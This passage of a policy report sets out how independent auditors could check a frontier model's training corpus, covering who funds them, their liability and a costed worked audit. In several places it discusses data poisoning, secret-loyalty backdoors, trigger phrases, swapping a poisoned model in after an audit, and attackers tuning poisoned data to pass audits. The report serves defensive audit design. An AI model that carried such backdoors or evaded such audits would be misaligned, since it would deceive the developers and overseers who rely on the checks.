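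Another person told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. The overlap would be especially large in a corpus audit, because the sources and proportions of the data are both trade secrets and evidence. An auditor could report that a filter missed 12% of planted documents without revealing much about how the filter works. Skew is harder to report without disclosing secrets, since a finding that 70% of the text about a border dispute favours one side reveals something about the data mix. The contract should therefore specify which kinds of results the auditor may always publish, before anyone knows the findings.

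### Who pays the auditor

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor may still be lenient with a client in the hope of being rehired the next year. Embedded evaluators can have the same problem. According to Stan, Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of Accenture.

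Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often consider an auditor's independence threatened if one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor charging $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million in annual fees to stay within the 10% limit. A large accounting firm could meet that requirement, but a small group of AI specialists might not, especially with so few frontier developers to work for. A strict limit could exclude some of the people who understand the data best.

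At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. The state could add the cost of audits to those fees and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still pay, but they could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work.

An auditor's independence depends on its affiliations as well as its funding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety. Such ties matter little when an auditor is checking hashes, but more when it has to judge whether a corpus is skewed.

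### Who can read the data

No single profession has all the skills for a corpus audit. Accountants know how to sample records and test a company's controls, but few could recognise a dangerous virology protocol. A virologist could, but might know nothing about cryptographic commitments or poisoned preference data. The audit would also need people who can read the corpus's main languages, and a legally authorised body to handle suspected abuse images.

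The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. A firm could meet that requirement with staff who test models but have never examined a training corpus. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. This seems to be the only practical arrangement for auditing a corpus, provided the lead auditor understands the data well enough to notice when two specialists have each assumed the other checked something.

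Many people with first-hand knowledge of frontier corpora have worked for the developers, and some still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks. They also suggest training academics as auditors. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect trade secrets but make the shortage of experts worse.

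### What an auditor risks by signing

Illinois's SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results. The bill sets fines for developers but none for auditors, so a careless auditor mainly risks its reputation and any claims under other laws. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body like the one that supervises auditors of US public companies. It could inspect an auditor's work and revoke its accreditation.

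Too much liability could also do harm. An auditor usually has far less money than the developer, and one lawsuit could ruin it. The developer might sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, or victims might sue over a favourable one if the model later caused a disaster. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could respond by refusing to examine the riskiest systems. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims can still hold someone responsible.

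An auditor can limit the risk by certifying only the checks it ran and their results. For the example corpus, it could sign a statement that it scanned every document in the committed corpus with a named classifier, that the classifier caught 297 of 300 planted documents, and that experts read a stated number of the documents it flagged. That statement would still be true if someone later found a different kind of backdoor. No auditor could responsibly certify that the corpus contains no poisoned documents, because no known method could support that claim.

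## A worked audit of a 100-trillion-token corpus

If an auditor can certify only the checks it ran, the choice and order of those checks matter a lot. This audit is an illustration, not an existing standard, and nobody has tried some of its steps on a corpus this large. It covers the example corpus of 100 billion documents and assumes that the developer cooperates and hires the auditor before training starts.

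### Records made before training

The records come first because nobody can reliably recreate them later. Banerjee and Aarne propose write-once storage, which lets people add and read files but never change or delete them. Corrections are saved as new versions alongside the old ones. The developer also periodically rehashes the stored files to find any that have been altered.

For each web page, the developer records the address and the time of collection. It also logs every filter and edit, so that investigators can work out which step let in any poisoned documents found later. For synthetic data, the developer records which model generated each sample. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to take special care with text from the model they are training, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs. They would also require several people to authorise any change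 to a dataset or filter, though two would be enough to stop an employee from acting alone.

Tracking is also central to "Plan A" in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note about attackers who try to give an advanced AI system a secret loyalty. Under Plan A, a company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another. Attackers then can't add unrecorded data, and the auditor can use the saved data to decide what to test.

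Plan B, which Forethought considers a stopgap, is the same without the tracking. Plan C consists only of audits of the finished model. Forethought suspects that frontier companies are now at Plan C, but gives no evidence about particular companies.

The text itself is cheap to store, but Banerjee and Aarne expect a storage bottleneck from saving the model's state at every training step. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, every copy of the weights takes up 2 terabytes. If the model trains on 50 million tokens per step, the run has 2 million steps, so saving every copy would take 4 million terabytes, or $200 million of disks at $50 per terabyte. Saving one copy every 10,000 steps would take only 400 terabytes and cost $20,000. An auditor who wanted to repeat part of the run would also need the optimiser's state, which would make each copy several times larger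 but still affordable.

Delay and staff friction are harder to avoid. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of their measures reduce productivity enough to deter companies. They also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams, which could make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole system. A developer could reduce the friction by automating the logs and requiring a second approval only for data going into a real training run. Researchers could then experiment freely on copies.

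The developer fails this step if a document has no source record, a file doesn't match its hash, or one person approved a change alone. Software can check all 100 billion documents and detect these faults with near certainty, but it can't determine whether a record was true when somebody entered it. To test that, the auditor can compare 300 randomly chosen records with outside evidence, such as web archives and suppliers' invoices. If all 300 are accurate, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all records are.

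### Tying the data to the model

The developer publishes its first commitment before training starts. The developer fails if a commitment is missing or late, or if it can't produce a requested document that matches the commitment. If every requested document matches, the auditor can be practically certain that nobody has changed those documents since the commitment, but not that the developer trained the model on them.

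The auditor runs the memory test that Choi and colleagues proposed and repeats some segments of training. With 200 saved copies of the model, each segment is 0.5% of the run, so repeating ten random segments would take 5% of the original computing. If the developer had falsified ten of the 200 segments, the auditor would have about a 40% chance of picking at least one of them. The memory test would add about 1.3% of the original computing, if it scales up from small models.

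A segment fails if the retrained weights differ from the saved ones by more than the agreed tolerance, or if too many listed documents show no sign of having been memorized by the model. A pass would be fairly good evidence that the corpus wasn't replaced wholesale, but almost no evidence that 250 documents weren't secretly added. Repeating the fine-tuning while the auditor watches gives a stronger result and costs much less.

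The auditor also has to check that the model the company released is the one that was audited. An attacker could leave the data alone, train a poisoned model separately and swap it in. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved one. The model fails this check if the hashes differ, but the auditor can trust a match only as much as the system that reports it.

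### Scanning all 100 billion documents

The auditor next has a small language model read the whole corpus and flag text that is hazardous, looks planted or tries to give instructions to an AI. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in that release. The text alone would therefore cost:

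100 trillion tokens × $0.10 per million = $10 million

Instructions for the model would also add to the cost. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that labels documents for safety and 17 other properties, using a prompt of about 800 tokens. Repeating a prompt that long for every document would add 80 trillion tokens and $8 million. An answer of ten tokens per document, at $0.50 per million tokens, would add $500,000, bringing the total to $18.5 million. Putting 20 documents in each request would cut the total to about $11 million, although the model might then label each one less accurately.

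Google Cloud charges $0.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so processing the text would cost $25 million, or $12.5 million at the half-price rate for work that can wait. OpenAI's *API Pricing* also lists a half-price discount for such work, which would reduce the $18.5 million to about $9 million if the discount covers Luna.

Few developers would send their corpus to another company, so the auditor would more likely run an open model on the developer's own chips, with the same safeguards that a remote search needs. The 4-billion-parameter model built by Idahl and colleagues takes 10.3 hours to label a million documents on one Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate, labeling the example corpus would take about 1 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 2,000 chips. That would cost about $2 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

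A scan this size is a modest step beyond existing work. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes how the company Essential AI used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label 23.6 billion web documents, about a quarter as many as in the example corpus. This took about a week on 512 chips. Any developer that trains on 100 trillion tokens could also afford to scan them. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six, so a scan with a 4-billion-parameter model, counting the instructions it must also read, would use about 1% of the computing needed to train a 200-billion-parameter model.

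The auditor should choose a model from a different developer, because the audited company's own model might share the fault the auditor is looking for. If the model refuses to label a document, the auditor should count the refusal as a flag. When Idahl and colleagues used commercial models to label their training examples, content filters sometimes blocked the problematic documents, which are the ones an auditor most wants to see.

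### From 100 million flags to 50,000 documents

If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents, people will have to review 100 million false alarms. The 0.1% is a fairly optimistic assumption. Idahl and colleagues measured how often their model agreed with a larger one, which doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so the auditor would have to measure that rate itself.

One minute per document is also optimistic for careful reading. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) budgets 2.5 minutes to read a news article. It pays annotators €25 an hour and experts €100, or about $27 and $109 at the paper's exchange rate. At that pace, reading 100 million documents would take more than 2,000 working years. It would cost about $113 million at the annotator rate, several times the cost of the scan.

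A stronger model can do most of this work. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Franzen. Reading the flagged documents would cost $200,000, the instructions $160,000, and a 100-token explanation of each decision $100,000. If the model cleared 99% of the false alarms, 1 million would remain. That rate may be too optimistic, because these are the documents the first model got wrong and many will be difficult. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes a search of a similar size, in which subject labels narrowed the 23.6 billion documents to 116 million about mathematics and a specialised classifier then picked the best of them.

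The auditor can then group similar documents, because false alarms tend to repeat. A hundred websites may carry the same news report about a nerve agent, and thousands of tutorials explain the same software flaw. If the groups average 20 documents, there are 50,000 groups. Reading the most suspicious document in each would take about 2,100 hours, a little over one working year, and cost $57,000. Sending a tenth of those documents to experts would add about $23,000.

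| Stage | Harmless documents still flagged | Hours to read them |
|---|---|---|
| After the small model | 100 million | 4.2 million |
| After the stronger model | 1 million | 42,000 |
| One document from each group | 50,000 | 2,100 |

Each stage can also lose poisoned documents. If each model recognises 90% of them and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, about 200 of 250 survive the second stage. Grouping helps if those documents share a trigger phrase and form a group of their own. If the attacker hid each one in a copy of a different harmless article, they would be scattered across many groups and the reader might never open one. The auditor should therefore also read about 15,000 of the million documents at random, which would take 625 hours and give a 95% chance of opening at least one of the 200.

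One confirmed poisoned document counts as a failure, because there are probably others. Hazardous text needs an agreed limit, since no filter removes all of it. The limit might be one document in a million, or 100,000 documents in the example corpus.

Planted test documents show how much to trust a clean result. If the two models together catch 243 of 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that they catch between 77% and 85% of documents of that kind. The auditor should also check whether the readers recognise the planted documents they open. These figures don't apply to kinds of poison the auditor didn't plant.

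### Reading by source and by topic

The auditor also has people read some documents that no model flagged. It chooses these by source, starting with new suppliers, pages where anyone can post, and data the developer added late in training. Suppose the developer bought five batches of a million documents each from new suppliers. Reading 12,000 documents from each batch would take 2,500 hours in total and cost about $68,000. A single poisoned document counts as a failure, and the auditor would then read much more from the same supplier. If the readers find none in a batch, the auditor can be 95% confident that the batch contains fewer than 250 poisoned documents that they would recognise.

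To check for skew, the auditor draws separate samples of documents on disputed topics. Labels like those in *Essential-Web v1.0* make these documents easier to find because they sort pages by subject. A researcher can write a search using the labels in under 15 minutes. The labels are too broad to isolate a single border dispute, so the auditor would still have to search by keyword within a subject such as politics.

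With 900 documents on each of 20 topics, the auditor would need about 750 hours of reading and could measure each share to within about three percentage points. A topic fails if its whole margin of error lies outside the range a panel set in advance. If the panel allowed 40% to 60% for one side, a measured 70% would fail, but 62% would be inconclusive. The auditor should expect about one of the 20 margins to miss the true share by chance, so it should draw a second sample before reporting a narrow failure. It could not draw conclusions about topics it didn't choose.

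### Reading the post-training data

People can read some post-training sets in full. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a public set, the Tulu 3 mixture, with 939,344 examples. At 2.5 minutes each, reading them all would take about 39,000 hours and cost $1.1 million, which a frontier developer could afford. A team of 40 could finish in six months, but that is slow when the developer releases models every few months.

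The auditor could begin with the parts most likely to change the model's character. The Tulu 3 mixture includes 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and one person could read those examples in a little over a year. Frontier developers' datasets may be much larger, and reinforcement learning can produce far more saved attempts than anyone could read, so software would have to check most of them.

Reading nearly a million examples is tedious, so the auditor should mix in known bad ones to find out how many the readers miss. The developer fails if a group of examples teaches behaviour that contradicts its published specification, if the grader rewards cheating, or if nobody can say which model generated a batch. After a full reading, the auditor can be fairly confident about faults that are visible in the text, but can't rule out subliminal learning.

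### Testing the model with what the data showed

Suppose the scan and the reading turned up 5,000 strange phrases that recur on unrelated websites. Testing each one as a possible backdoor trigger in 20 prompts takes 100,000 queries. With 200 tokens in and 500 out per query, these would cost about $540 at GPT-6 Sol's prices. A backdoor that produces gibberish would be obvious, but one that inserts faulty code into a particular company's software would appear only in a realistic programming task.

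The auditor also tests the model on the skewed topics and on hazardous subjects, and checks it for traits of any model that generated its training data. The auditor should keep some tests secret from the developer's staff. Forethought is concerned that an attacker who knows the auditing methods could keep adjusting the poisoned data until the model passes.

If a phrase reliably triggers harmful behaviour, that is a clear failure, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it. A clean result is much weaker evidence. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed about half of the maliciously fine-tuned models in their experiment, even with the training data and a test adapted to that data. An auditor of this corpus might do better with more time, but should assume it could miss a well-hidden behaviour.

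### What the auditor reports

The report should give each result with its own error rate. A single overall score would hide the difference between a hash check that is almost certain and a memory test that nobody has tried at this scale.

The auditor also needs to list what it did not check. For this audit, the list might include pictures and video, languages with no planted test documents, saved attempts that no person read, and model versions that only the developer's staff use. The auditor should also name any data it asked for and didn't get. A developer that insists on removing this list fails the last step, because readers would assume the unchecked items had passed. Even with the list, readers have to trust that the auditor did the work it describes, unless someone else can inspect its records.

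### The cheapest version worth having

A developer that won't pay for all of this could still buy a useful audit.

| Work | Full audit | Cheapest version |
|---|---|---|
| Records, commitments and saved data | Everything described above | The same |
| Link between data and model | Memory test and ten retrained segments, about 6% of training compute | One fine-tuning run repeated while the auditor watches |
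| Pretraining documents | Full scan for $2 million to $25 million, a second pass for $460,000, then about 6,000 hours of reading | 1,200 documents that the developer's filters removed, 50 hours of reading |
| Post-training examples | Every one read, $1.1 million | All screened by a strong model for under $5,000, and the 20,000 most suspicious read for $23,000 |
| Tests of the model | Guided by all the data | Guided by the post-training data |

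The reading and screening in the cheapest version would cost well under $100,000. Even with the cost of the auditor's own staff, the total might fit within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most limited audit. The developer would also have to pay for the record-keeping.

The cheapest version of the audit concentrates on post-training because a few thousand examples at that stage can change a model's behaviour, and people can read that many. The auditor might detect a large, clumsy poisoning attack from the 1,200 removed documents, but would otherwise learn very little about the content of the pretraining corpus and would have to say so.

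The commitments and the saved data matter most, because the developer can postpone the scan but must make the commitments before training. Waiting may also make the scan cheaper, since OpenAI priced Luna and Sol at half their predecessors' price or less.
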